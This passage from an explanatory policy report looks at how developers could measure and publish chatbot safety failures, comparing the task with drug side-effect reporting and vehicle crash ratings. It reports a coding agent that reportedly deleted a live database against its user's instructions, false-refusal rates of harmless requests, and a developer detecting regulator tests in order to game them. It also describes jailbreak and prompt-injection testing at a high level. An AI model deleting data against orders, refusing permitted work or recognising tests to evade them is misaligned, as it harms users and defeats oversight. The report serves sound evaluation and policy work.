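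The score also combines the familiar attackers with the held-out one. Astra's 91.5% could mean that it refused 91.5% of the attacks in each half, or that it refused every familiar attack and only 83% of the unfamiliar ones. The second result would be much more worrying, because real attackers will use methods that OpenAI hasn't trained on. Publishing a separate score for each half would show which result occurred.

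The second kind of test used attackers that probed the model, read its answers and changed their approach over several turns. OpenAI scores the model by attacker budget, the number of attempts allowed. With a budget of 100, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the 100 attempts. OpenAI plots the results as a curve over different budgets and reports that Astra did better than earlier models. It used none of these attackers in training and says they were quite different from the ones it did use, so this test is better evidence than the fixed one that the improvement extends to new attacks.

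OpenAI ran both kinds of test without Astra's production safeguards, so the finished product should stop more than 91.5% of these cyber attacks.

A third test, run with safeguards switched on, measured how attack success changes as attackers get more attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, attacked Astra by hiding instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model reads while working for a user. This attack, called prompt injection, lets an outsider turn a user's AI agent against the user. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

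The success rate after 100 attempts is hard to predict from the 8.5% rate after 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.6%, and the rate after 100 attempts would be about 45%. If Astra could be broken in only 8.5% of the scenarios, however many attempts were made, the rate would stay at 8.5%. Gray Swan's results for one and ten attempts help to show which is closer to the truth, which is a good reason to publish the rates for several numbers of attempts instead of only the last.

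### Searches for a way past the whole system

OpenAI also looked for jailbreaks that could get past Astra and its safeguards together. Automated attackers tried old jailbreaks, variations on them and new techniques. On OpenAI's benchmark, the old cyber jailbreaks and their variations produced no working attacks. The search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added defences against these jailbreaks.

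One part of this search used about 200,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 23 years on a single chip, counting only the computing that Astra itself needed. The attackers could also see Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules for the safeguards, which customers can't, so a real attacker would find the search harder. However, the 200,000 hours measure the developer's effort and don't show how long the first successful jailbreak took to find.

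Four private firms then attacked the system and were told which layer had blocked them. OpenAI reports they found no jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get answers that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how capable the model remained. That check is sensible because some jailbreaks leave a model too impaired to be dangerous. But the result doesn't mean the firms never got a forbidden answer.

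Anthropic's outside testers, who mostly attacked Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, had mixed results. One firm spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. Another, Trajectory Labs, got the model to exploit a flaw in a web browser, but needed five days to adapt a method it had developed against an earlier version of the safeguards. It then spent about five more days looking for a universal jailbreak and didn't find one.

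These searches give an idea of how much skilled work an attacker would need, but they don't produce a rate comparable to the 91.5%.

### Counting expert hours

AISI has used expert time as its main measure for several years. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail test would give every developer the same result. AISI reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart. The UK government describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

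An overall rate also hides how much the time needed to find a jailbreak varies by type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies reported that a biological jailbreak took about five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Closed systems took about 15 times as much effort to break as open-weight models. More capable models weren't much more secure, since capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributes improved resistance to engineering work on safeguards, so a buyer shouldn't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to misuse.

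The hours needed to break a safeguard are easier to interpret than a percentage, and they roughly measure the effort an attacker would need. A safeguard that takes ten minutes to break stops almost nobody, while one that takes seven hours might stop someone acting on impulse, but not a government or an organised criminal group. Anthropic also sets its standard in terms of time, and expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

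But expert hours are an inconsistent measure. AISI warned that the hours it spent on Fable 5 didn't measure how robust the safeguards were compared with others, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. A later team might be faster just because it started with AISI's notes. AI attackers could also reduce the human time needed, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

Testers also need access to the models. AISI tested Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release. If developers decide which models outside experts can test, the public may get figures for expert hours on some models but not on their successors.

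Finally, the hours measure the cost of discovery. Someone who copies a finished jailbreak may need only a few minutes.

### What a developer could disclose

A disclosure rule could ask for any of four measures, and each leaves out something that an attacker could exploit.

| Measure | What it would show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate at a stated budget | The risk from one kind of attacker | Products may rank differently at another budget |
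| Curve over many budgets | How much persistence helps | Stops at the largest budget tested |
| Expert hours to find a universal jailbreak | The cost of finding a general method | Varies with the testers' skill and access |
| Time to repair | How long a reported method keeps working | Leaves out methods that nobody reported |

Time to repair matters because Anthropic and AISI both expect attackers to find some jailbreaks. Suppose someone discovers a serious one every 60 days. If the developer takes 18 days to fix each one, attackers have a working method 30% of the time. Cutting the repair time to three days reduces that to 5%, even though the safeguards are no harder to break. OpenAI and Anthropic have both set up round-the-clock teams to respond to new jailbreaks.

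The Fable 5 episode shows how hard it can be to measure repair time. Eighteen days passed between the US export controls of 12 June and Anthropic's announcement that they had been lifted. Bove (2026) reported for Fortune that the government and Anthropic worked together on the model for about two weeks of that time, so the 18 days include official review as well as engineering. Anthropic had suspended the model on the first day, which stopped the attacks long before it had a new classifier. A useful report would state separately how long it took to contain a jailbreak and how long it took to fix it.

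The figure would also have to specify which jailbreak it covers. In the first days, outsiders weren't sure which finding had alarmed the government. SiliconANGLE (2026) mentioned both AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak and a press report that pointed to Amazon's finding. The new classifier targeted Amazon's technique, and blocking that quickly doesn't show that the developer has dealt with AISI's.

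The curve would probably be the best addition to current system cards. OpenAI already makes one for Astra without its production safeguards. It could run the same adaptive attacks on the finished product and publish the two curves together. It could also separate the results for biology and cybersecurity where publishing them wouldn't help attackers choose a target. Developers could then report how many hours experts took to break the safeguards, which would cover the skilled, creative attacks that an automated test may miss. If the testers find nothing, the developer should report their hours as a minimum, such as "more than 20", because they might have succeeded with more time.

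Each of these measures needs a false-refusal rate next to it. SecureBio found that Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless biology requests, down from 99% for Sol, so Astra's better protection came with nearly five times as many false refusals. OpenAI cautions that some of the high scores for jailbreak resistance for GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, may reflect a general tendency to refuse.

### Weighing rare catastrophes against common minor failures

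An overall success rate counts a recipe for a prank and real help with a biological weapon as one failure each. Suppose a chatbot has two weaknesses. The first lets through 10,000 mildly harmful answers a year, which together cause one death. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll of the second is:

10,000 / 1,000 = 10 deaths a year

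Given these numbers, the developer should fix the second weakness first, even though it would cause no failures in most years. A developer trying to lower its overall failure rate would start with the first weakness instead.

Nobody knows whether the chance is really 1 in 1,000. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll falls to one death in ten years, and the common failure becomes more urgent. Attack tests can't settle this, because the chance also depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack and whether they could manage the other steps. People who distrust catastrophic estimates fairly object that a large enough imagined disaster can outweigh any harm that has actually happened. But it would be absurd to wait until enough catastrophes had happened to measure the chance reliably.

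A severity scale can avoid some of this guesswork by rating what each jailbreak makes possible. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do scores 0, however easy it is. Reviewers can raise a score, for instance when an unreliable method has revealed one critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it.

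The score can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, but today it would score 0 because any security scanner can find the flaw.

The scale still doesn't produce one overall figure. Suppose one company has 200 level 1 jailbreaks and another has a single level 4 jailbreak. If each level is five times as serious as the last, the level 4 jailbreak counts as much as 125 at level 1, and the first company looks worse. If the multiplier is ten, it counts as much as 1,000, and the second company looks much worse. Anthropic says only that each step is "several times more serious", so a total would depend on a multiplier that nobody has agreed on.

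Publishing the number of jailbreaks found at every severity level would let readers apply their own weights. Anthropic partly does this in its card for Fable 5.1, reporting in the summary that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. That is the most important level to report, but the statement would be true whether testers had found none or twenty at the next level down.

Testing should also be more demanding when the possible harm is greater. For minor misuse, the success rate of an ordinary user with a few attempts is a reasonable guide, because the total harm depends on how many people succeed. For a biological weapon, a single success could cause catastrophic harm, so developers should judge their safeguards by how the most skilled attackers perform with the largest budget the developer can afford to test.

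## What drug side-effect reporting and vehicle safety ratings show

Drug and car regulators have spent decades counting how often products hurt people, so their record gives some idea of what a disclosure rule for chatbots could achieve. A drug's label gives side-effect rates from clinical trials, and companies, doctors and patients report individual cases once the drug is on sale. Cars get star ratings based on laboratory crash tests, and public records list deaths on the road.

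### Side-effect rates on drug labels

Drug labels in the European Union sort each side effect into a frequency band. The European Commission's guideline for these labels defines five bands:

| Term on the label | Share of patients affected |
|---|---|
| Very common | At least 1 in 10 |
| Common | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Very rare | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

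On this scale, the invented chatbot's 15 unsafe replies would be "common" as a share of conversations about suicide (1%) but "very rare" as a share of all conversations (0.0015%). Drug companies have less freedom to choose the denominator, because the guideline defines it as people who took the drug at the recommended dose and for the recommended time.

Companies take side-effect rates from placebo-controlled trials where they can and don't subtract the placebo rate. If 6% of patients on a drug and 4% on a placebo get headaches, the label lists headaches as common, even though the drug probably accounts for only two of the six percentage points. For a serious effect that also occurs in patients on the placebo, such as suicide, the label can give both rates.

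Several of the guideline's rules would improve what AI developers publish now. A label can't describe a drug as "well tolerated", which is about as informative as OpenAI's "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". When a label describes a drug's benefits, it can't give a relative figure without the absolute ones. Under that rule, OpenAI would have to publish the rates before and after its 65% fall in bad replies. If two sources put a side effect in different frequency bands, the company normally has to use the more frequent one.

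The guideline also covers side effects that no trial has recorded. If reports suggest a new side effect that none of 3,600 trial participants had, the company divides 3 by 3,600, gets an upper limit of 1 in 1,200, and lists the effect as rare. Claude Fable 5's updated score on simulated self-harm conversations was 100%, but the test was too small to rule out a 6% failure rate. Under the same rule, Anthropic would have to list failures as "common" until it ran a larger test.

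### Who has to report, and when

Drug trials are too small to find every danger. A trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including nobody who gets a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000. If two million people later take the drug, about 200 of them will have the reaction.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects adverse-event reports after it approves a drug. The federal regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) gives manufacturers 15 days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital admissions, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the label doesn't list it. Manufacturers report other events every quarter for three years after approval, and then once a year. Doctors and patients can also send reports, but don't have to.

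A manufacturer must report an adverse event even if it doubts that the drug was responsible, and it must also report cases where the drug failed to work as expected. A company that doesn't report can lose its approval to sell the drug. Under the rule, a report isn't an admission that the drug caused the harm. A similar clause in a chatbot law would partly address the worry that published failures will be used as evidence in court.

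For years, the FDA collected reports of drug side effects in a database called FAERS. According to an FDA presentation, it held about 24 million reports going back to 1969. In March 2026, the agency began replacing FAERS and its other databases with a single system, AEMS. The FDA had been processing about 6 million reports a year on all kinds of products across seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. It now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

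### Why reports don't give a rate

The FDA warns that nobody can use these reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. The agency hasn't verified the reports, and some are duplicates or lack basic information. When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, the cause may be the disease it was treating or another drug. The database doesn't record how many people took the drug without any trouble. Reporting also changes over time, and an FDA presentation lists publicity and time on the market among the causes.

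The biggest problem with side-effect databases is that most cases never reach them. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. These studies looked for side effects intensively, for example by monitoring hospital patients, and then checked how many had been reported. In the median study, 94% had gone unreported. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

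The reporting gap varies widely, so regulators can't assume it is 94% for every side effect and multiply the reports by about 17. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian hospital, staff had reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions. A hundred reports would imply 2,500 cases at the first rate and about 140 at the second.

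Even the reports that do arrive often leave out important details. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* found that FAERS and the Canadian database contained only 30% of the information the researchers looked for. The British database contained 40% and the Danish one 51%, though the researchers didn't check the same items in each.

### Finding a signal without a denominator

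Regulators can still compare drugs by looking at the mix of reports each one receives. Suppose a database contains these reports:

| | Liver failure | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides liver failure's share of drug A's reports by its share of all other drugs' reports:

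(30 / 1,000) / (2,000 / 200,000) = 3% / 1% = 3

Liver failure makes up three times as large a share of the reports for drug A as for other drugs. *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate*, which examined reports on a drug for high potassium, used a common rule for deciding when such a result deserves attention. The rule requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 between the two shares, and a chi-square value of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Drug A easily meets the rule, with a chi-square of about 40.

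But *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* notes that no universally accepted standard exists. The choice of comparison also matters. *Comparative analysis of adverse drug reaction reports for leukotriene receptor antagonists* compared each of three asthma and allergy drugs only with the other two, so a side effect that all three caused equally often might not stand out, though it would in a comparison with every drug on the market.

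The ratio doesn't depend on how many people took drug A, so it is useful when nobody knows that number, but it can also mislead. If drug A received another 1,000 reports, all of nausea, liver failure's share would fall to 1.5% and the signal would disappear, even though the same 30 people had liver failure. A chatbot that was worse than its rivals at everything could look normal by this measure.

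A signal is only a reason to investigate. The FDA lists new signals every quarter, and its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* says that a drug's appearance on the list doesn't mean the agency has concluded that the drug has the risk. After investigating, the agency may decide that no action is needed, or it may require a new warning, restrict how doctors use the drug, ask for more data, suspend sales, or withdraw the drug from the market.

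### How reports helped remove a drug

Side-effect reports can lead to a drug's withdrawal. Like other statins, Bayer's cholesterol drug cerivastatin occasionally caused rhabdomyolysis, a severe breakdown of muscle that can destroy the kidneys. Bayer withdrew it in August 2001, after the FDA had received reports of 31 deaths from the condition among American users.

FDA staff compared the statins by the number of reported deaths per prescription. Staffa, Chang and Green published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2002.

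| Drug | Reported deaths from rhabdomyolysis per million prescriptions |
|---|---|
| Cerivastatin | 3.16 |
| Lovastatin | 0.19 |
| Simvastatin | 0.12 |
| Atorvastatin | 0.04 |

None of these figures is the true death rate, since doctors probably left many deaths unreported. But the statins can still be compared if under-reporting was about equally bad for each. Differences in reporting could fully explain even the smallest gap in the table only if doctors were almost 17 times as likely to report a death on cerivastatin as one on lovastatin.

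The reports worked here because the harm was severe and unusual, several similar drugs were available for comparison, and pharmacies had counted the prescriptions. Regulators would have found it much harder to spot a drug that slightly raised the number of heart attacks, because heart attacks are already common. Suicide among chatbot users is more like the heart attacks than the muscle breakdown, because many people who never use a chatbot also take their own lives. A modest increase would therefore be hard to detect from reports.

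### How Sentinel counts the patients

The FDA has a second system, Sentinel, that supplies the missing denominator, the number of people who took a drug. Congress called for it in 2007. Insurers and health systems keep their own records of what patients took and what treatment they later needed. The FDA sends them all the same query, and they run it on their own computers and send back summary counts. The agency can then calculate, for example, how many of the people who took a drug later had a stroke, without collecting everyone's medical records in one place.

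An early version of Sentinel helped the FDA investigate dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. The agency had received many more reports of serious bleeding with dabigatran than with warfarin, the older alternative. But FDA staff reported in 2013 that, in insurance records, new users of dabigatran had 1.6 bleeds in the stomach or gut per 100,000 days of use, compared with 3.5 for new users of warfarin. For bleeding in the skull, the rates were 0.8 and 2.4. The likely explanation is that doctors were reporting problems with the new drug but no longer bothered to report familiar problems with the old one.

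Even with a denominator, the first comparison was not fully reliable. In 2014, the FDA released a study of more than 134,000 Medicare patients that matched the two groups more carefully. Dabigatran users had fewer strokes, less bleeding in the skull and fewer deaths, but more major bleeding in the stomach and gut. The first comparison had been right about bleeding in the skull, but its result for the gut was probably wrong because the people taking the two drugs differed in age and health.

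A similar system could work for chatbots. A regulator could send every large developer the same definition of an unsafe reply and the same sampling method, and each developer would return its counts while the conversations stayed on its servers. The main difference is that an insurer has little reason to hide the side effects of a drug it didn't make, whereas a developer would be reporting on its own product, so someone independent would have to recheck a sample. An insurer also learns about a bleed from the hospital's bill, but a developer gets no such notice when a user comes to harm.

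### Proposals for AI adverse-event reports

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would bring drug-style reporting to AI, including the American Medical Association's request for adverse-event reports on mental-health chatbots. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader proposal, based on a comparison of 11 existing reporting systems, mostly American, for drugs, vaccines, aviation, vehicles and computer security, and a review of 21 studies of how well such systems work. It recommends requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting anyone report less serious ones voluntarily. Reports would go to existing agencies where possible, so a report of an AI failure in a medical device would go to the FDA.

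Gailmard and colleagues argue that event reports also leave companies less discretion than periodic self-assessments, because an event triggers the report. That is true of a death that makes the news, but less true of a harmful conversation that only the developer can see, because the developer must notice it before reporting it.

In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues also favour compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They suggest that a developer could be exempt from some compulsory reporting if it tests its model sufficiently before release and publishes a summary. This would give companies a reason to test, but the exemption seems unwise for chatbots. Regulators collect drug reports because even good trials miss things, and a developer that tests thoroughly can still fail to think of a problem. Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe event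 reports as a complement to randomised trials and large studies.

Under-reporting isn't always as severe as it is in medicine. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported to the US aviation regulator. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. A bird strike is also a sudden event that trained staff recognise and know how to report. By contrast, a chatbot can encourage a user's delusion over weeks, and the person best placed to report it may be the user, who believes the delusion.

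A developer that can define a failure in advance would do better to sample its own conversations than to wait for reports. Unlike a drug company, which has to hear about a side effect from someone, the developer already has the text of the harmful reply. Reports are more useful for harms that nobody has thought to count. For example, the Human Line Project's accounts of delusional spirals describe how the problem develops, which a developer needs to know before it can look for more cases.

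*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and the limits of such a collection. It catalogues public reports about AI agents, systems that act through tools such as email or a code editor. Merging duplicates reduced 602 candidate reports to 487 records. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes.

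In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those actions (24%) harmed someone. When Kumar and colleagues excluded the ten websites that contributed the most records, the share rose to 40%. Many of the records came from security researchers who found a flaw and reported it before anyone exploited it. Of 199 such disclosures in the full catalogue, only two involved real harm, compared with 87 of 92 accidents with no attacker. The 24% therefore mostly reflects who publishes reports about AI agents, and Kumar and colleagues explicitly warn against using it as a failure rate.

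Fully autonomous agents caused harm in 54% of their records in the catalogue, compared with 8% for agents that needed a person's approval. Human approval may well make agents safer, but these figures don't prove it. The catalogue contains hardly any real-world incidents involving agents that needed approval, and nobody knows how many agents of either kind were running without trouble.

### How a car earns its stars

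American car ratings come from controlled crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began publishing crash-test results in the late 1970s and started giving stars for them with the 1994 models. In the frontal test, a car with dummies in its front seats hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour. Sensors measure the forces on each dummy's head, neck, chest and thighs, and NHTSA converts each measurement into an estimated chance of serious injury. It then combines them:

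chance of any serious injury = 1 − (1 − head) × (1 − neck) × (1 − chest) × (1 − thigh)

Suppose the four chances are 4%, 3%, 6% and 1%. The result is:

1 − 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.94 × 0.99 ≈ 13.3%

NHTSA divides this combined chance by 15%, roughly the average for cars when it designed the current system, and gets a relative risk of 0.89. A relative risk below 0.67 earns five stars and one below 1.00 earns four, so this dummy's result earns four. If the manufacturer fitted a better airbag that cut the chest figure to 2%, the combined chance would fall to 9.7% and the relative risk to 0.64, earning five stars.

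Frontal crashes count for 5/12 of the overall rating, side crashes for 4/12 and rollover risk for 3/12. Frontal ratings are comparable only between cars of similar weight, because the test crashes each car into a fixed barrier, which is like hitting an identical car. If a small car with five stars collides with a large one with four, the small car may protect its driver less well.

The original star system also used fixed limits. A car earned five stars for frontal protection if the estimated chance of serious injury was 10% or less, however well its competitors did. Manufacturers added airbags, improved seat belts and strengthened their cars, partly to meet legal requirements and partly to do well in the tests. By the mid-2000s, the great majority of new cars had four or five stars for frontal crashes, and the ratings no longer helped buyers much.

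NHTSA made the tests harder starting with 2011 models. It put a dummy representing a small woman in the front passenger seat, measured injuries to more parts of the body, and added a side crash into a pole. An unchanged car could lose a star, so buyers couldn't compare new ratings with old ones. Most new cars have since returned to four or five stars overall. In late 2024, NHTSA decided to add tests of four driver-assistance features, including automatic braking for pedestrians.

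A chatbot test would probably become too easy much faster than a vehicle safety test. Several of OpenAI's older tests are already too easy. If a regulator took 17 years to revise a chatbot test, as NHTSA did with its star ratings, every developer would get top marks for most of that time.

### Whether the ratings predict real deaths

A laboratory score is worth publishing only if it helps predict what happens in real crashes. Researchers can check whether it does because the United States has recorded every fatal crash on its public roads since 1975.

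In 1994, NHTSA's Charles Kahane studied whether crash-test results predicted deaths in real collisions, using about 400 head-on collisions between two cars in which both drivers had worn seat belts. He compared the two drivers in each collision because both had gone through the same crash. After allowing for the cars' weights and the drivers' ages, he found that a driver in a car with good test results was about 20% to 25% less likely to die than a driver in a car with poor ones.

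Teoh and Lund (2011) compared driver death rates in side crashes with vehicle ratings from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a group funded by insurers that runs its own tests. They divided the number of drivers killed in driver's-side crashes between 2000 and 2009 by the estimated number involved, and adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of vehicles rated "good" were 70% less likely to die in these crashes than drivers of vehicles rated "poor". Every vehicle in the study had side airbags, so the ratings measured more than whether a car had them.

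Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) compared ratings from Euro NCAP, the European testing programme, with the injuries that police recorded in two-car crashes in Sweden.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kahane | Good and poor US frontal test results | 20–25% fewer deaths |
| Teoh and Lund | "Good" and "poor" side ratings | 70% fewer deaths |
| Kullgren and colleagues | Five and two European stars | 10% fewer injuries of any kind, 23% fewer deaths or serious injuries, 68% fewer deaths |

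The European estimate for deaths alone is uncertain by 32 points either way. But the pattern makes sense, because the tests measure protection against severe injuries and predict those better than bruises. The three studies show that cars with better ratings protected people better, but none shows that the ratings themselves saved lives.

There is good evidence that testing changed how manufacturers build cars. In 2012, the Insurance Institute introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. The first 11 cars tested were all luxury or near-luxury models, and only three did acceptably well. By 2016, according to the institute, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a "good" rating. However, some companies had strengthened mainly the side that the test hit.

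The effect of ratings on buyers is harder to isolate, because a car often gets a better rating after a redesign, and a redesigned car tends to sell better anyway. Since 2007, US law has required the window sticker of every rated new car to show the government's star rating, so buyers at least see it. A manufacturer might also improve a car to avoid embarrassment, even if few customers look at its rating. Similarly, publishing how often a chatbot's safeguards fail could be useful even if most users ignored it.

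### Crash rates for driverless cars

Driverless cars are a closer match for chatbots than ordinary cars, because software controls what they do and the company can change it at any time. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars and some driver-assistance systems. It now generally allows five days to report serious crashes. Gailmard and colleagues describe a one-day deadline for driverless-car crashes, which NHTSA relaxed in 2025.

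NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drove, so these reports alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. A company with 50 crashes may be safer or more dangerous than one with five. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, does publish its mileage.

In 2024, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo used 7.1 million miles of driving in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles to compare the company's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas.

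| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 0.6 | 2.8 | About 80% lower |
| Reported to the police | 2.1 | 4.7 | 55% lower |

The human benchmark took a lot of work to build. City streets have more crashes per mile than motorways, so comparing Waymo with a national average would have been unfair. People also don't report many minor crashes, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own. NHTSA has estimated that roughly a third of crashes that injure someone are never reported to the police.

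Severe crashes are so rare that their rate is uncertain even for a large fleet. After 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers, with a plausible range of 39% to 99%. Measuring deaths alone takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock at RAND, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The same rule of three limits what a small test of a chatbot can prove.

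Waymo's own staff did these studies, but outsiders can check much of the work because the crash reports are public and compulsory. A company that leaves something out of a report can face a penalty. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. If a chatbot company published its own failure rate today, there would be no comparable check on the number of failures.

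### What carries over to chatbots

A drug stays the same for years, while a developer may change its chatbot every few weeks. A rating based on one version could be out of date before anyone reads it. Waymo's approach helps because it counts crashes over all the miles its cars drive, whatever software they are running. But an average over a long period can hide a bad update. If a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations about suicide for 11 weeks and in 5% for the next two, its failure rate for the quarter is only about 1.6%. A developer should also give a separate figure for each major update.

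Star ratings work because every car faces the same crash. A fixed set of realistic conversations could similarly test how a chatbot responds to people in distress. It would reveal little about how well safeguards stop people seeking weapons, because an attacker, unlike a crash barrier, looks for weak points and can keep trying new approaches. Frequency bands have a similar weakness because they would describe only the chance of failure on a single attempt.

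It is also harder to tell whether a chatbot caused harm than whether a car hit a pedestrian. If someone who has talked to a chatbot for months dies by suicide, the chatbot may have contributed, made no difference or delayed the death. Drug regulators face the same difficulty and rely on placebo groups to deal with it. Similarly, a developer could give a new safeguard to a random group of users first and compare their replies from the chatbot with those other users get. This would show whether the safeguard reduced bad replies. Showing that it reduced deaths would require far more users, as well as data on what happened to them, which developers don't have.

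| Feature | Self-harm in ordinary use | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency bands with a fixed denominator | Would work | Misleading, because attackers can keep trying |
| Reports of individual events | Useful for harms nobody expected | Useful, if details stay private until a fix |
| The same query to every company, as in Sentinel | Would work with outside checks | Misses attacks that nobody detected |
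| Standard public test, as for cars | Would work if testers renewed it often | Needs attackers who adapt |
| Rate per unit of use with a human benchmark | The rate would work, but no good benchmark exists | Neither would work |

The human benchmark is missing because nobody has measured how often friends, relatives or strangers online respond badly to someone who mentions suicide. Crisis counsellors are an imperfect comparison because they have training and their callers have chosen to ask for help. A developer could more easily compare each version of its chatbot with the one before.

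Car ratings also earned trust because researchers compared the laboratory scores with road deaths and found that they matched reasonably well. Chatbot tests haven't yet earned trust this way. A regulator could run an equivalent check by giving ten chatbots the same self-harm test and then auditing a sample of real conversations from each. If the chatbots that did best on the test also failed least often with real users, parents could rely on the test scores between audits. If they didn't, the regulator would know to change the test before publishing star ratings.

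## Would companies game the published figures?

Published failure rates or star ratings would give developers a reason to make their chatbots safer, but also a reason to improve their scores without improving safety. A measure tends to become less reliable once people gain or lose by it, a problem known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

A failure rate is useful because it normally rises and falls with the number of people who get dangerous replies, which is harder to observe. But the developer controls the chatbot and much of the measurement, and can change either in ways that lower the rate without reducing dangerous replies. One way to check whether a lower rate reflects a real improvement is to measure something closely related that the company had no incentive to improve.

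### The untested side of the car

Carmakers strengthened many models to do well in the front-corner crash test that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced in 2012, which at first hit only the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports the results of running the same 40 mph test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all rated "good" for the driver's side. Only one would have rated "good" on the passenger's side, while three would have rated "acceptable", two "marginal" and one, the Toyota RAV4, "poor". The crash pushed the RAV4's structure inward by up to 13 inches more on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened.

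Drivers did get better protection. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, since every car has a driver. But the rating was a poor guide to protection in the passenger seat, and more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014.

IIHS also put two of the SUVs through an older test, in which a larger part of the front hits the barrier. Both, including the RAV4, protected the two sides about equally. According to the institute, this is because countries where people drive on the left run that test on the other side, so carmakers that sell worldwide have to strengthen both. IIHS added a passenger-side version of the newer test in 2017. FenderBender (2018) reported that five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating on it in a round of tests.

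### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests because their software detected when a test was running and turned on the full pollution controls only then. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* says the company sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, including Audis and Porsches.

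The cheating began with 2009 models, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) didn't formally accuse Volkswagen until September 2015. Repeating the standard laboratory test more carefully would not have exposed the cheating, because the cars ran cleanly during the test. Regulators uncovered the software after an independent analysis, according to NACS's *EPA Will Road Test All New Vehicles to Check Emissions*. Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims, a total of about $7,300 per car.

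A chatbot developer could cheat in a similar way by recognising a regulator's test prompts and sending them to a more cautious model. This would be technically easy, since OpenAI already moves some sensitive conversations to safer models for legitimate reasons.

### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing how many patients died after heart bypass surgery at each hospital and under each surgeon. They adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons wouldn't look worse for taking difficult cases.

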